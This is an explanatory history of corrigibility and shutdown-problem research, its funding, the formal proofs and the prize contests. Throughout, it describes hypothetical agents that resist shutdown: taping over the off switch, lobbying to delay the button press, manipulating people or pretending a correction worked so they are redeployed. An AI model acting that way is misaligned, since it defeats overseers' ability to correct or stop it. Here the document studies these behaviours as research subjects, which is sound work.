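By 2021 Turner was uneasy about impact penalties. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he expected somebody to adjust the penalty too far, and that maximising an objective seemed the wrong way to think about getting the properties people want from advanced AI. When he finished his doctorate in 2022, he called attainable utility preservation "pointless" for aligning human-level AI, though he still thought it was cool that it worked. He also regretted not leaving research on impact and power-seeking much earlier. He had stayed because the topics had clear boundaries and it felt good to prove new theorems.

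Turner's more specific objection to the power-seeking paper was that it treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, reward determines which behaviour gets strengthened. A network rewarded for fetching coffee might learn habits for getting around a kitchen without reward ever becoming its goal. He added a footnote to the paper saying that its assumption is roughly true in some cases, such as a chess program rewarded only for winning, and false in others. In October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper so that it would stop misleading people about how reinforcement learning produces power-seeking. He was still proud of the mathematics and of the 281 theorems in his thesis.

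A second paper, which NeurIPS accepted in 2022, dropped the requirement that the agent act optimally. It covers any decision-making process that someone could aim at different outcomes by changing a setting, including an agent that picks the best of a few randomly sampled plans. Turner thought this one might apply to real systems.

Another impact researcher, who was at DeepMind, agreed with Turner about impact measures but not about power-seeking. This researcher argued that the formal paper had helped explain the problem to machine learning researchers, who took it more seriously than the earlier informal essays, and that it might also help somebody design systems without the incentive to seek power. Turner doubted that anyone would look back and say that alignment might have failed without his theorems. That is a very high standard for a student's thesis, and the DeepMind researcher's defence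 seems fair, since persuading sceptical colleagues was a real use for the work.

The $30,000 paid for only part of this work. The paper on attainable utility preservation credits CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The power-seeking paper credits both and the Long-Term Future Fund, without giving amounts. Turner's supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli, had support from the National Science Foundation.

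In January 2023 the fund's grantmakers gave Turner $220,000, more than seven times the first grant, for a year of work on two different subjects, shard theory and mechanistic interpretability. Shard theory is the idea that trained networks, like people, have many drives triggered by different situations, rather than a single fixed goal. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what happens inside a network. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*, a page by the same grantmaking team, justifies the unusually large stipend by citing his earlier research and what he could have earned in industry. It also mentions his mentoring of younger researchers.

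That month Turner found that by changing some of the numbers inside a maze-solving network, he could make its mouse ignore the cheese. He and his students then used the technique to steer language models. By November he was working at Google DeepMind. The grantmakers had backed Turner in 2019 for how he worked, despite doubts about his topic, so it is not surprising that they kept funding him when he changed topics. The first grant worked very well as a way of finding a good researcher, but it did much less to keep anyone working on corrigibility.

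### The AI Alignment Prize

Before his first grant, Turner had won $10,000 from the AI Alignment Prize, which anyone could enter with recent public writing on AI alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano ran the prize. Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in the MIRI review, funded it. They had planned to give away $5,000 in the first round, but tripled the sum because the entries were better than they had hoped (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano 2018, *Announcement*).

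| Entry period | Entries | Awards | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | More than 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 entrants | 2 | $10,000 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The four rounds paid $60,000 in 17 awards, an average of about $3,500. Turner received $2,500 in the third round for an earlier approach in which the agent may make only approved kinds of change (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). He received $7,500 in the fourth round for attainable utility preservation. Ryan Carey won $2,500 in the same round for a post on "counterfactual corrigibility", the only winning entry with "corrigibility" in its title.

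In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize after the fourth round because fewer people were entering each time. Slepnev, who had suggested closing it, said in the comments that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige was the stronger incentive, but that it would shrink along with the number of entries. He also admitted that a project that wasn't growing was no fun to run, and that he had no good ideas for making it grow. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month, and readers were still reminding him long after that deadline.

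A commenter who worked on LessWrong, the forum that hosted the contest, looked through the list of winners. As far as they could tell, every winner either worked on alignment full-time or had financial support that let them concentrate on it. The commenter never entered because they had a job and thought a winning entry would take about a month. Others in the discussion had also stopped bothering to enter, because the prizes seemed to go to people who would have done the work anyway.

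Turner replied that he didn't quite fit. He had developed his first winning idea while taking courses and doing research on molecule design. He spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on it, often on walks or when he was bored in class, and solved one of its main problems in about five hours on a flight to Portland. He had no research funding during the school year, but as a doctoral student he could think about what he liked for much of the day, which is hard in most jobs.

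The prize did prompt some new writing. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, who won first prize in the opening round, said his post had sat in his drafts for months, one-fifth written, and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. Vanessa Kosoy, also of MIRI, said that without it she would probably not have written her prizewinning research agenda, or at least not so soon. Both already had salaries. The prize money got them to write down ideas they had, which is useful and fairly cheap, but it didn't pay for the time anyone needed to develop those ideas.

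Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) drew a complaint that the top prize in the second round had gone to a 67-page paper that was already under way. Christiano answered that he wanted good alignment research to be reliably paid, and that if the judges rewarded only work the prize had caused, every winner would have to pretend it had caused theirs. His argument would be stronger for a prize that people could count on, and this one lasted about a year. One commenter suggested promising the money for a long time ahead, since few people will start a six-month project for a contest that may not exist when they finish.

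### Koen Holtman's proofs

Koen Holtman, the self-funded systems architect, worked on corrigibility itself for longer than Turner did, without a post at any of the institutes. In a 2019 paper, he returned to Armstrong's method of compensating an agent for being switched off. He proved that a safety layer of this kind removes the incentive to resist shutdown, even in an agent that can rewrite parts of itself, as long as nothing in its surroundings is strong enough to break the layer. In 2020 he extended the method so that people could replace the agent's goal as well as switch the agent off.

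Holtman thought a third paper, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), was the best place to start. It describes an agent that plans in an imaginary world, which its designers have deliberately made different from the real one, and then carries out the planned actions in reality. To add an off switch, the designers make pressing it do nothing in the imaginary world.

The coffee robot shows why this works. In the real world, it expected 9 points if it left the switch alone and 9.5 if it taped over the switch, so it used the tape. In the imaginary world, nobody can stop the robot, so it gets the full 10 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9.5 if it uses the tape. It therefore leaves the switch alone. When somebody presses the switch in the real world, the robot stops because the designers built in the stop command separately.

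In this simple form, such a robot shares two weaknesses with earlier indifferent agents. It has no reason to repair a broken switch, and a stranger can exploit it with a bet that pays out only if the robot is still running.

In late 2022, while criticising a new contest on the shutdown problem, Holtman wrote that the technical problem was "mostly solved". When a reader asked for the papers, he supplied a long annotated list that included several of his own and others from DeepMind and Berkeley. He said that MIRI had proved only that one approach to corrigibility failed, not that corrigibility was impossible, and that the 2014 report had started a myth that the problem was extremely hard. He thought the report had used the wrong kind of hypothetical reasoning, which does explain why its agent built a mechanical arm to press its own button.

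The reader who had asked for the list said that an AI would have to search for plans that reach a goal in order to do something people can't yet do, such as find a theory of quantum gravity. He suspected that the methods on the list worked only for systems too weak to do that. Holtman agreed that search was needed and said that his agents do search, but that they judge the consequences of each plan in a world that the designers choose.

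A second reader thought it would be a big deal if Holtman had solved the version of the problem that MIRI had failed to solve. But the reader objected that the solution was for a toy world and that "mostly solved" was misleading as a description of real systems. The reader thought the hard part was that nobody can say exactly what goals a training process will produce. Holtman answered that until somebody builds human-level AI, both optimists and pessimists can only speculate about how hard it will be to make it corrigible. He expected future systems to learn explicit models of the world, which engineers could then alter, and governments to ban some of the dangerous designs.

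The two sides were largely talking about different problems. Holtman had good answers for an agent whose designers can edit its planning process and choose which world it plans in. Engineers can do this with some systems, but today's language models have no separate world model that anyone knows how to edit in this way, so the second reader's objection is stronger for them.

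## Why formal corrigibility theory went quiet from 2018 to 2022

Holtman appears to have written every formal paper on corrigibility published between 2018 and 2022, and to have funded the work himself. In the previous four years, at least a dozen people at several institutions had written such papers.

There are five plausible explanations for the quiet. Funders may have preferred research on machine-learning systems. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018. Its researchers may have moved to other problems, or decided that work on corrigibility had stalled. The work may also have continued under other names. The evidence is strongest for the move to other problems and the continuation under other names. It is weakest for a shortage of money, because MIRI and CHAI, which had started much of the theory, both had more money in these years than before.

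### Papers by year

In the table, a paper counts as formal if it mathematically defines what it means for an agent to accept shutdown or a new goal, and proves something about which agents do. Adjacent papers are about interruption, side effects, power-seeking or an agent's incentives to interfere with its goals and overseers. Each paper appears under the year of its first public version.

| Year | Formal corrigibility papers | Adjacent papers |
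|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and colleagues | 0 |
| 2015 | Armstrong | 0 |
| 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 2 |
| 2017 | Carey; Wängberg and colleagues | 1 |
| 2018 | None | 1 |
| 2019 | Holtman | 4 |
| 2020 | Holtman (two papers on one design) | 2 |
| 2021 | Holtman | 2 |
| 2022 | None | 1 |
| 2023 | Carey and Everitt; the first papers by university philosophers | Not counted |

The number of formal papers fell slightly, from five in the first four years to four in the next five. If the two papers on the off-switch game count as adjacent work, the early total is three and there is no fall. Carey presented his paper at a conference in 2018, so dating papers by conference would fill that year's gap. A longer search would probably add papers to both periods. The number of authors is a better sign that something changed, because it drops from five to one even without the off-switch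 papers.

Adjacent research grew from three papers before 2018 to ten between 2018 and 2022. DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote seven of the ten, and Turner was first author of the other three. So research on the subject had largely moved from nonprofits and universities to salaried staff at DeepMind and one doctoral student.

Holtman noticed the gap at the time. In the summer of 2019, he collected about 60 papers, many of them by looking for work that cited the 2015 version of MIRI's report. He dropped any that only mentioned corrigibility or that described the problem without contributing to a solution, and was surprised that only a few were left. He described the search in a forum thread, *Question*, and added that the pace of research seemed to have picked up a bit since mid-2019, though he hadn't repeated the search.

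Holtman also found more blog posts and comments about corrigibility than he could read. MIRI's *November 2018 newsletter* linked to one on counterfactual corrigibility, the subject of Carey's prizewinning post. People also argued online about whether a training method proposed by Paul Christiano would make a system corrigible without anyone designing it to be, a question Holtman had not seen discussed in any paper. People were still interested in corrigibility, but few were turning their arguments into definitions and proofs.

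The thread started because a reader thought MIRI's reading list on corrigibility was out of date. The respondent listed the only major changes to MIRI's research guide since mid-2015, most of which replaced or added general reading, and admitted that the guide was missing a lot of new material. CHAI had last updated its own list in April 2017. A newcomer would have had trouble learning what others had tried.

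### The same problem under other names

Holtman had begun to avoid the word "corrigibility" because people used it for too many different things, and he said several other authors avoided it too. MIRI's definition required that a corrigible agent not try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Many later authors required only that the agent obey once somebody had pressed the button, even if it had manipulated people beforehand to prevent that.

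He preferred terms such as "reward tampering", which means interfering with whatever determines the agent's reward, and recommended a 2019 paper on it by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter as an overview of the field. Russell's book *Human Compatible*, also published in 2019, refers to "the problem of control". In 2020 Armstrong and three DeepMind researchers published a paper on agents that learn their reward function as they go and may be able to manipulate what they learn. The paper gives conditions that prevent this. The 2014 report had raised a similar concern about manipulation.

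Much of the research continued under other names, but most of it didn't ask whether a single design could meet all of the 2014 conditions. For example, an agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it may still let its off switch break. Years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* still found that the existing literature did not specify goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. The change of names explains what many researchers were doing in these years better than it explains the lack of theorems.

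Holtman did pursue the original question. In his 2019 paper, an agent runs a car factory. Each petrol car earns it 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol car production, and loses it 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after six time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

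In the simulations, the agent switched to electric cars as soon as people pressed the button, but it lobbied to delay the press whenever lobbying had any effect. When each round of lobbying gained it 1.5 steps, it delayed the press for the factory's entire 25-step life. Raising the post-press reward for an electric car to 2 stopped the lobbying. At 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press, much as the over-rewarded coffee robot pressed its own switch. Holtman's safety layer has the agent calculate the right compensation when people press the button, an idea he credits to Armstrong's 2015 paper.

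All the simulations in the paper ran in less than two seconds on one processor core. In 2020 Holtman also described an agent that provably met every condition he had taken from the 2014 report but was still less corrigible than people would want. So formal research was still producing results and took little computing power, but the people who had posed the problem had little contact with it. When the 2019 paper came up in a later online discussion, Yudkowsky hadn't seen it before, and said he would be very surprised if the claims in its abstract were true.

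### MIRI's money and its silence

Soares announced in *2018 Update* (November 2018) that MIRI would keep most of its results to itself. Under this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, staff would publish only after an explicit decision to do so, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

Soares thought that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and that writing them up took time away from research. He also worried that a better understanding of how to align AI might help people build more powerful AI. He thought a discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation, would be safe to share because it makes the answer more trustworthy without making anything faster. But sharing a discovery like probability theory might be dangerous, since probability theory was central to the development of modern machine learning. He didn't think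 MIRI could tell in advance which kind its results would be. Researchers also reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nobody would pass on what they said.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, on the group's decision to go silent. He thought it was useful, if only because others would learn what happens when a research group does this.

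Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get comments from outsiders and raise money, since donors would have less work to judge. He wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't adopted such a policy years earlier. It had come to seem workable partly because funding was less of a bottleneck, so more money may have helped MIRI to publish less.

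The figures below come from Open Philanthropy and from MIRI's messages to its supporters: MIRI (2017), MIRI (2018), MIRI (2019) and MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020).

| Year | MIRI's money | MIRI's research and publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy, for three years | Starts new research directions alongside its older theory |
| 2018 | $946,981 from 345 donors in the year-end appeal | Decides to keep most new results internal |
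| 2019 | Asks donors for $1 million in the year-end appeal | Has doubled its research team in two years; most work isn't public |
| 2020 | About $6.4 million received by late December; spending slightly above $7.4 million | Publishes some theory on other subjects; reports that its main private project has largely failed |
| 2021 | Plans to spend $6 million to $7.5 million | Looks for a new strategy |

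Lack of money can't fully explain the quiet at MIRI or CHAI. MIRI's income roughly quadrupled from about $1.6 million in 2015 to its 2020 level. Open Philanthropy provided about $4.4 million of the 2020 total, more than its entire three-year grant to MIRI from 2017. It also more than doubled CHAI's yearly funding when it renewed the center's main grant in 2021, but the count includes no formal corrigibility paper from Berkeley between 2018 and 2022. At Oxford, a hiring freeze limited what FHI could do from 2020, but the university imposed it for reasons other than a shortage of donors.

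Donors had to take more on trust. The Long-Term Future Fund gave MIRI $100,000 in 2020 even though much of MIRI's research was secret (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2020*, 2020). Helen Toner, the fund manager who explained the grant, relied on the team's track record, the quality of some recent hires and *The Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of a MIRI decision theory paper.

MIRI's secrecy policy probably prolonged the gap in formal corrigibility theory, but it came too late to have started it. The policy dates from the end of 2018, and the last paper in the count with MIRI's backing was Carey's 2017 paper, which MIRI funded. MIRI's own researchers had released their formal report in 2014. The policy also didn't apply to Berkeley or keep MIRI from publishing theory on other subjects. It may still have hidden some relevant work, since one of MIRI's new directions was to experiment with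 "specific alignment problems" that Soares didn't name.

### Other problems or a dead end

According to Soares, the new research grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and himself, the three MIRI researchers who co-wrote the 2014 report. Fallenstein had started an earlier version about three years before Soares's announcement, so around 2015, soon after the report came out. That timing is strong evidence that the original team began moving on long before the secrecy policy.

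MIRI's researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which engineers train neural networks. They wanted a method whose workings people could understand from the start. MIRI wrote much of its code in the programming language Haskell, and its *2018 in review* (2019) listed Edward Kmett, a noted Haskell developer, among its new research staff. In a later summary of its history, MIRI described this research as an "engineering-heavy" set of directions and its main focus from 2017 to 2020. Soares listed the early statement of corrigibility among the institute's past contributions.

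By December 2020, Nate Soares thought MIRI's project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He wasn't sure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to different experiments.

MIRI's end-of-year post also highlighted about 20 public write-ups, none with "corrigibility" or "shutdown" in its title. MIRI's favourites were Scott Garrabrant's new way of modelling the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and a theory called infra-Bayesianism by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. Infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. Carey's faulty robot was in that position, so some of MIRI's theory may eventually help with corrigibility even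 though it is about other problems.

Holtman had the impression that MIRI worked on corrigibility by encouraging research on decision theory and on agents that are part of the world they reason about. This suggests that people there thought corrigibility had to wait for better foundations, rather than that it was hopeless.

Some evidence suggests that MIRI's researchers considered the problem stuck. The designs in the 2014 report and most of the later repairs had failed, and Soares and Fallenstein had seen more questions ready for study in other parts of their agenda. But in 2018 Soares didn't give this as a reason for moving to new research. He said that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new research, whereas the older research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. This was a practical advantage because MIRI was hiring and many of its staff thought time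 was short. It seems to have influenced the researchers at least as much as any judgment about corrigibility.

### What the funders wanted

Open Philanthropy did favour machine learning. In 2021 it invited proposals for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems. The four areas it listed were measuring and forecasting risks, improving human feedback, understanding what happens inside networks, and making AI truthful and honest. A theorem about an idealised agent's off switch would not have fitted easily into any of them. This preference may have affected what young researchers chose to study. But by then formal work had already been scarce for several years, and Open Philanthropy had been giving MIRI more money than ever.

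The Long-Term Future Fund was open to funding theory. In 2019 it gave Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel $30,000 for research on self-reference using several branches of abstract mathematics. In 2020 it gave Kosoy $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of AI alignment. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists another $100,000 for Kosoy, which covered half of a two-year stipend, and MIRI paid the other half.

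Explaining the first Kosoy grant in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), Oliver Habryka wrote that it had been very hard to find technical AI safety researchers who excited him. In the fund's *August 2019* (2019), he had written that he had plenty of ideas for projects he would rather fund, but mostly had to choose among the people who applied. If few applicants wanted to work on corrigibility, the fund would make few grants for it, whatever its managers thought of the topic.

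The Long-Term Future Fund's managers were familiar with corrigibility. The fund's *September 2020* report (2020) introduced two new managers, including Adam Gleave, who later tested the off-switch game with Rachel Freedman. The fund was also growing fast. Its *May 2021* report (2021) predicted that it would spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. In the *July 2021* report, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported a further $675,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn.

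The next table lists grants whose stated purpose names corrigibility, shutdown, impact or power-seeking, with side effects counted as impact.

| Payout report | Total for all purposes | Grants that name the topic | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | $875,150 | Turner, mild optimization and corrigibility | $30,000 |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | None | $0 |
| April 2020 | $552,900 | Vincent Luczkow, impact minimization | $10,000 |
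| September 2020 | $394,200 | Turner, power-seeking | $30,000 |
| November 2020 | $505,000 | None | $0 |
| May 2021 | $1,650,795 | Turner, side effects | $30,000 |
| July 2021 | $982,469 | None among 16 of the 18 grants | $0 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | Conor Sullivan, stop-button video game; Alana Xiang, corrigibility agenda | $130,000 |

These six grants, out of more than 400, total $230,000 of about $17.5 million, or 1.3% of the money. Only two of them mention corrigibility by name. The largest, $100,000, was for a video game to explain the stop-button problem to the public and to people in science and engineering. The other five, for research, total $130,000, or about 0.7% of the money. As the fund grew, the topic's share fell from 3.4% in April 2019 to 1.1% in the last report.

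A count by title is only a rough guide. Turner's first grant covered more than corrigibility. The count leaves out a $44,668 grant to Lee Sharkey for research on monitoring AI agents "for the purpose of control", and $150,000 in unrestricted gifts to MIRI, which could have spent some of that money on corrigibility. In the last report, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. The table also omits the rounds of November 2019 and late 2021. For April 2020, it uses the sum of the listed grants because the fund's stated total of $488,350 is lower.

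The lists also omit rejected applications. In the last period the fund rejected half of the applications that passed an initial screening, and some of those may have been about corrigibility. So Habryka's remarks are better evidence of a shortage of applicants than the table is. The grants show that a theorist could get money from this fund, and that very little of the money went to work described as corrigibility.

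### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a major donor to AI safety and related causes, collapsed in November 2022. At the end of that year, the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants because less money was available for such projects. The new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. Applications had also roughly doubled, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly 40% of the grants that met the higher standard.

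The collapse came too late to have caused the quiet years. The boom before it didn't end them, probably because it was too short for new people to learn the subject and publish. Interest in the shutdown problem began to recover as money was getting scarcer. A prize contest for work on the problem opened in late 2022, and Xiang's $30,000 grant to develop a research agenda on corrigibility followed in January 2023, after the fund had raised its standards.

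## The 2022 to 2023 prize contest on the shutdown problem

The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022, wanted to attract new people as much as new ideas. One organiser, Akash Wasil, had been a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, working on technology for mental health, until he learned how fast AI was advancing, according to TechCongress' *Akash Wasil*. Another, Olivia Jimenez, had led programmes to build up AI safety research at American and Indian universities, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Olivia Jimenez*.

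They first described the project as a "talent search". In *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, Wasil offered $500 for a question that bright high school students could answer in several hundred words without a background in machine learning. His team liked Yudkowsky's question of how to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Soares had noted that it combines the difficulty of aiming a capable AI at a chosen goal with the difficulty of keeping it cautious and willing to shut down. But the team worried that contestants would get lost in molecular biology, and that there were few impressive answers short of solving the whole alignment problem.

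The final version had two parallel contests, roughly one for each difficulty. The first covered goal misgeneralization, in which a trained model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, a robot that always found the coffee by the window during training might learn to head for windows. The second covered the shutdown problem as the 2015 corrigibility paper had posed it.

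### Rules, money and results

Entrants submitted at most 500 words and could attach longer material as a supplement. They could propose a solution, define the problem more precisely or point out a new obstacle. Anyone proposing a solution had to explain how it dealt with the difficulties in the 2015 paper and how it might fail. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers said their main audience was people who had never done alignment research, but they encouraged full-time alignment researchers to enter too. They knew of only a handful of serious attempts at either problem. They later moved the deadline from 1 March to 1 May 2023.

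Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 over a year and a half for the shutdown contest. It updated that figure in January 2024, six months after the results came out, so the original amount may have been different.

Wasil, posting as Akash (2023), announced the results on 13 July in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. The two contests had drawn 118 submissions, and the judges awarded seven final prizes.

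| Winner | Contest | Prize | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 | Two theorems and a proposed solution |
| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 | A proof that two attractive conditions conflict |
| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | Shutdown | $6,000 | Tests for language models, written by language models |
| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 | A way to make shutdown worth something to the agent |
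| Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralization | $11,000 | A mathematical account of how training produces the wrong goal |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralization | $6,000 | A method for explaining an agent's behaviour with simpler and simpler circuits |
| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralization | $5,000 | A theory of how people predict each other's values |

The final prizes totaled $61,000, including $39,000 for the shutdown winners. Wasil also reported five honorary mentions of $1,000 each but listed six people. If there were five, the contests paid $66,000 in total, or about $560 per submission.

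The largest prize was far below the advertised maximum of $100,000. The organisers had reserved anything above $20,000 for exceptional entries, so the judges evidently found none. Open Philanthropy spent more on its own essay contest on AI risk, paying the winners $225,000 in August 2023, according to its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023).

The judges seem to have rewarded understanding at least as much as workable ideas. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher on the panel, wrote that Ruthenis's proposal wasn't particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Judging entries this way makes sense for finding talented researchers, but it is less clear that it helps solve the shutdown problem.

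Thornley's entry came closest to doing both. He proved that the problem is hard even for agents that meet weaker conditions than those assumed in the 2015 paper, and used the theorems to look for a solution. Soares, another judge, liked how Thornley broke the problem into separate assumptions and argued about which ones a designer could weaken. Soares also wanted the entry to be much shorter.

Perez's group found that answers from models trained on human feedback expressed a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Richard Ngo of OpenAI, the third judge, considered the individual tests limited but useful as a start on automating such work. Perez had advised the contest, so only his three co-authors received the money. Biyani and colleagues now record how models behave when they receive a shutdown request, instead of recording their stated preferences as Perez's group did.

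### Snyder's impossibility proof

Snyder posted *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* under the name Audere the day after the deadline. It gives two conditions that an agent should meet if its designers want it to be indifferent to some event, such as its own shutdown, and otherwise good at pursuing its goal.

The "sane pure bets" condition says that if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. The "weak indifference" condition says that the agent should prefer an action that is better whether or not the event happens, even if the two actions make the event more or less likely. Without this second condition, an agent might pay to change the odds, for instance by bribing somebody to stay away from its button.

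In Snyder's example, Northland and Southland are at war. The agent can bet on the winner but is supposed to be indifferent to who wins. It has to send its bet by courier, and the courier is such an eloquent pacifist that whichever country he visits will probably surrender, leaving that country a 10% chance of winning. He also charges 0.1 extra to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
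|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

An ordinary utility maximiser would rig the war. It might bet on Southland and send the courier to Northland, paying the extra 0.1 so that its bet would probably win. Weak indifference rules this out, because the same bet pays 0.1 more if the courier goes to Southland, whoever wins. But an agent that meets both conditions can't settle on anything:

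1. If the courier goes to Northland, the odds are the same for either bet. The agent prefers to bet on Southland, for 0.8 instead of 0.1.
2. A bet on Southland is 0.1 cheaper if the courier goes to Southland, whoever wins. The agent prefers to send him there.
3. If he goes to Southland, the odds are again the same for either bet. The agent prefers to bet on Northland, for 0.8 instead of 0.1.
4. A bet on Northland is 0.1 cheaper if the courier goes to Northland, whoever wins. The agent prefers to send him there, which is the option it rejected in step 1.

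Steps 1 and 3 follow from sane pure bets, and steps 2 and 4 from weak indifference. Snyder showed that a similar circle exists for any utility function that doesn't assign every outcome the same value. An agent with consistent preferences must therefore break at least one of the conditions in some situation. The shutdown problem could still be solvable, since a good design might break a condition only where it does no harm.

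Utility indifference breaks the sane pure bets condition. Snyder imagined a utility-indifferent agent whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in a year's time. Somebody offers it a bet on whether people will press its shutdown button, and seals the bet in a container for 364 days so that it can't affect what they do. The agent will take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely. Readers of the 2014 report had found a similar weakness in a repaired version of its agent. Such repairs keep having problems because, as the proof shows, no compensation formula can make the agent both indifferent and sane about bets in every situation.

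Soares thought the proof would be useful because people could ask which of its conditions a proposal breaks and how the designer justifies breaking it.

Some readers doubted that a corrigible agent should meet the conditions. One described an AI that wants to raise human intelligence as soon as possible. It can run careful studies or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and makes people love the AI. Hardly anybody would press the shutdown button in either case, so the sane pure bets condition favours the virus. The condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on whether the AI has manipulated people into not wanting one.

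Another reader suggested building an AI that cares only about what happens while its switch is on. A defender of the proof pointed out that this AI would risk a million dollars to win one cent on a bet that nobody would press its button. The reader who suggested the design was less troubled by such bets than by an AI that plans how to achieve its goals after a shutdown. These are good reasons to give up sane pure bets rather than weak indifference, and the proof allows designers to do so.

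### Nelson's proposal

Nelson started from the fact that an agent can value an action for the information it brings as well as for the reward. In this proposal, people shut the agent down, correct its beliefs about its goal, and may then put it back to work. An agent that isn't sure of its goal could prefer to be shut down, because its corrected successor might do better.

Suppose pursuing the right goal is worth 100 and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance its current goal is right. It expects correction to raise that chance to 95%. Even if people restart it with only 80% of its abilities, shutdown is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76, compared with 60 for carrying on. An agent that is certain of its goal expects 100 from carrying on and 80 from shutdown, so it would rather not be corrected.

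The off-switch game from Berkeley has the same weakness. Nelson's agent also has to expect a better correction after shutdown than it could get by staying on and studying people. MIRI's argument about fully updated deference is a reason to doubt that the agent will always expect this.

Nelson listed several practical limits. A large model's beliefs are hard to interpret, so correcting them would take a lot of resources. Training would contain few cases of agents freely choosing to shut down. An agent might also pretend that the correction had worked so that people would redeploy it. Ngo agreed that the idea would probably need ways of finding out what a powerful model believes, but he thought it useful to formalise incentives that last through modification and redeployment.

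### Complaints about the panel and the format

The contest's website named four judges: Soares, Ngo, Wentworth and Lauro Langosco, a Cambridge doctoral student and lead author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization. A researcher posting as JanB wrote in *All of JanB's Comments + Replies* that the problems were well chosen but the panel would look very odd to people in machine learning. JanB took a quick look at the judges' publications and found one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among the four. JanB feared outsiders would conclude that the alignment community had plenty of money but couldn't find a single senior researcher who took its ideas seriously.

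Sam Bowman, who was helping with another AI safety contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He expected fair judging and perhaps some good work. But he thought that large prizes, subjective criteria and a panel from a small, insular community would look fishy to established researchers, which would cancel out much of the benefit. He admitted that his own contest raised some of the same concerns, though it had a more measurable standard and a larger, more varied panel.

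The organisers replied that they had picked the judges for their expertise, since few people had thought much about these two problems. They pointed to Ngo's job at OpenAI and Soares's 500-odd citations, and said the machine learning researchers they had consulted before the launch hadn't found the contest extremely weird. They also said they weren't mainly trying to attract established researchers, and that nobody had yet defined the problems well enough for precise grading. JanB was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of the people in JanB's lab would react badly.

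The organisers' answer is reasonable for a contest aimed at beginners. But JanB had also said the problem was easy to fix and offered to suggest names. In the end, Soares, Ngo and Wentworth judged the final round, and Langosco and three others judged the first.

Holtman welcomed the attempt to draw people to corrigibility, because almost nobody worked on it, but he objected to the format. He thought that calling a 500-word essay contest a research contest might offend actual researchers. He had also read in the rules that about ten undergraduate and graduate students would judge the first round. The organisers explained that students would screen entries only if a great many arrived. They also said they would often ask the writers of promising summaries for something longer. Holtman found this more sensible and advised them to say so on the contest's home page.

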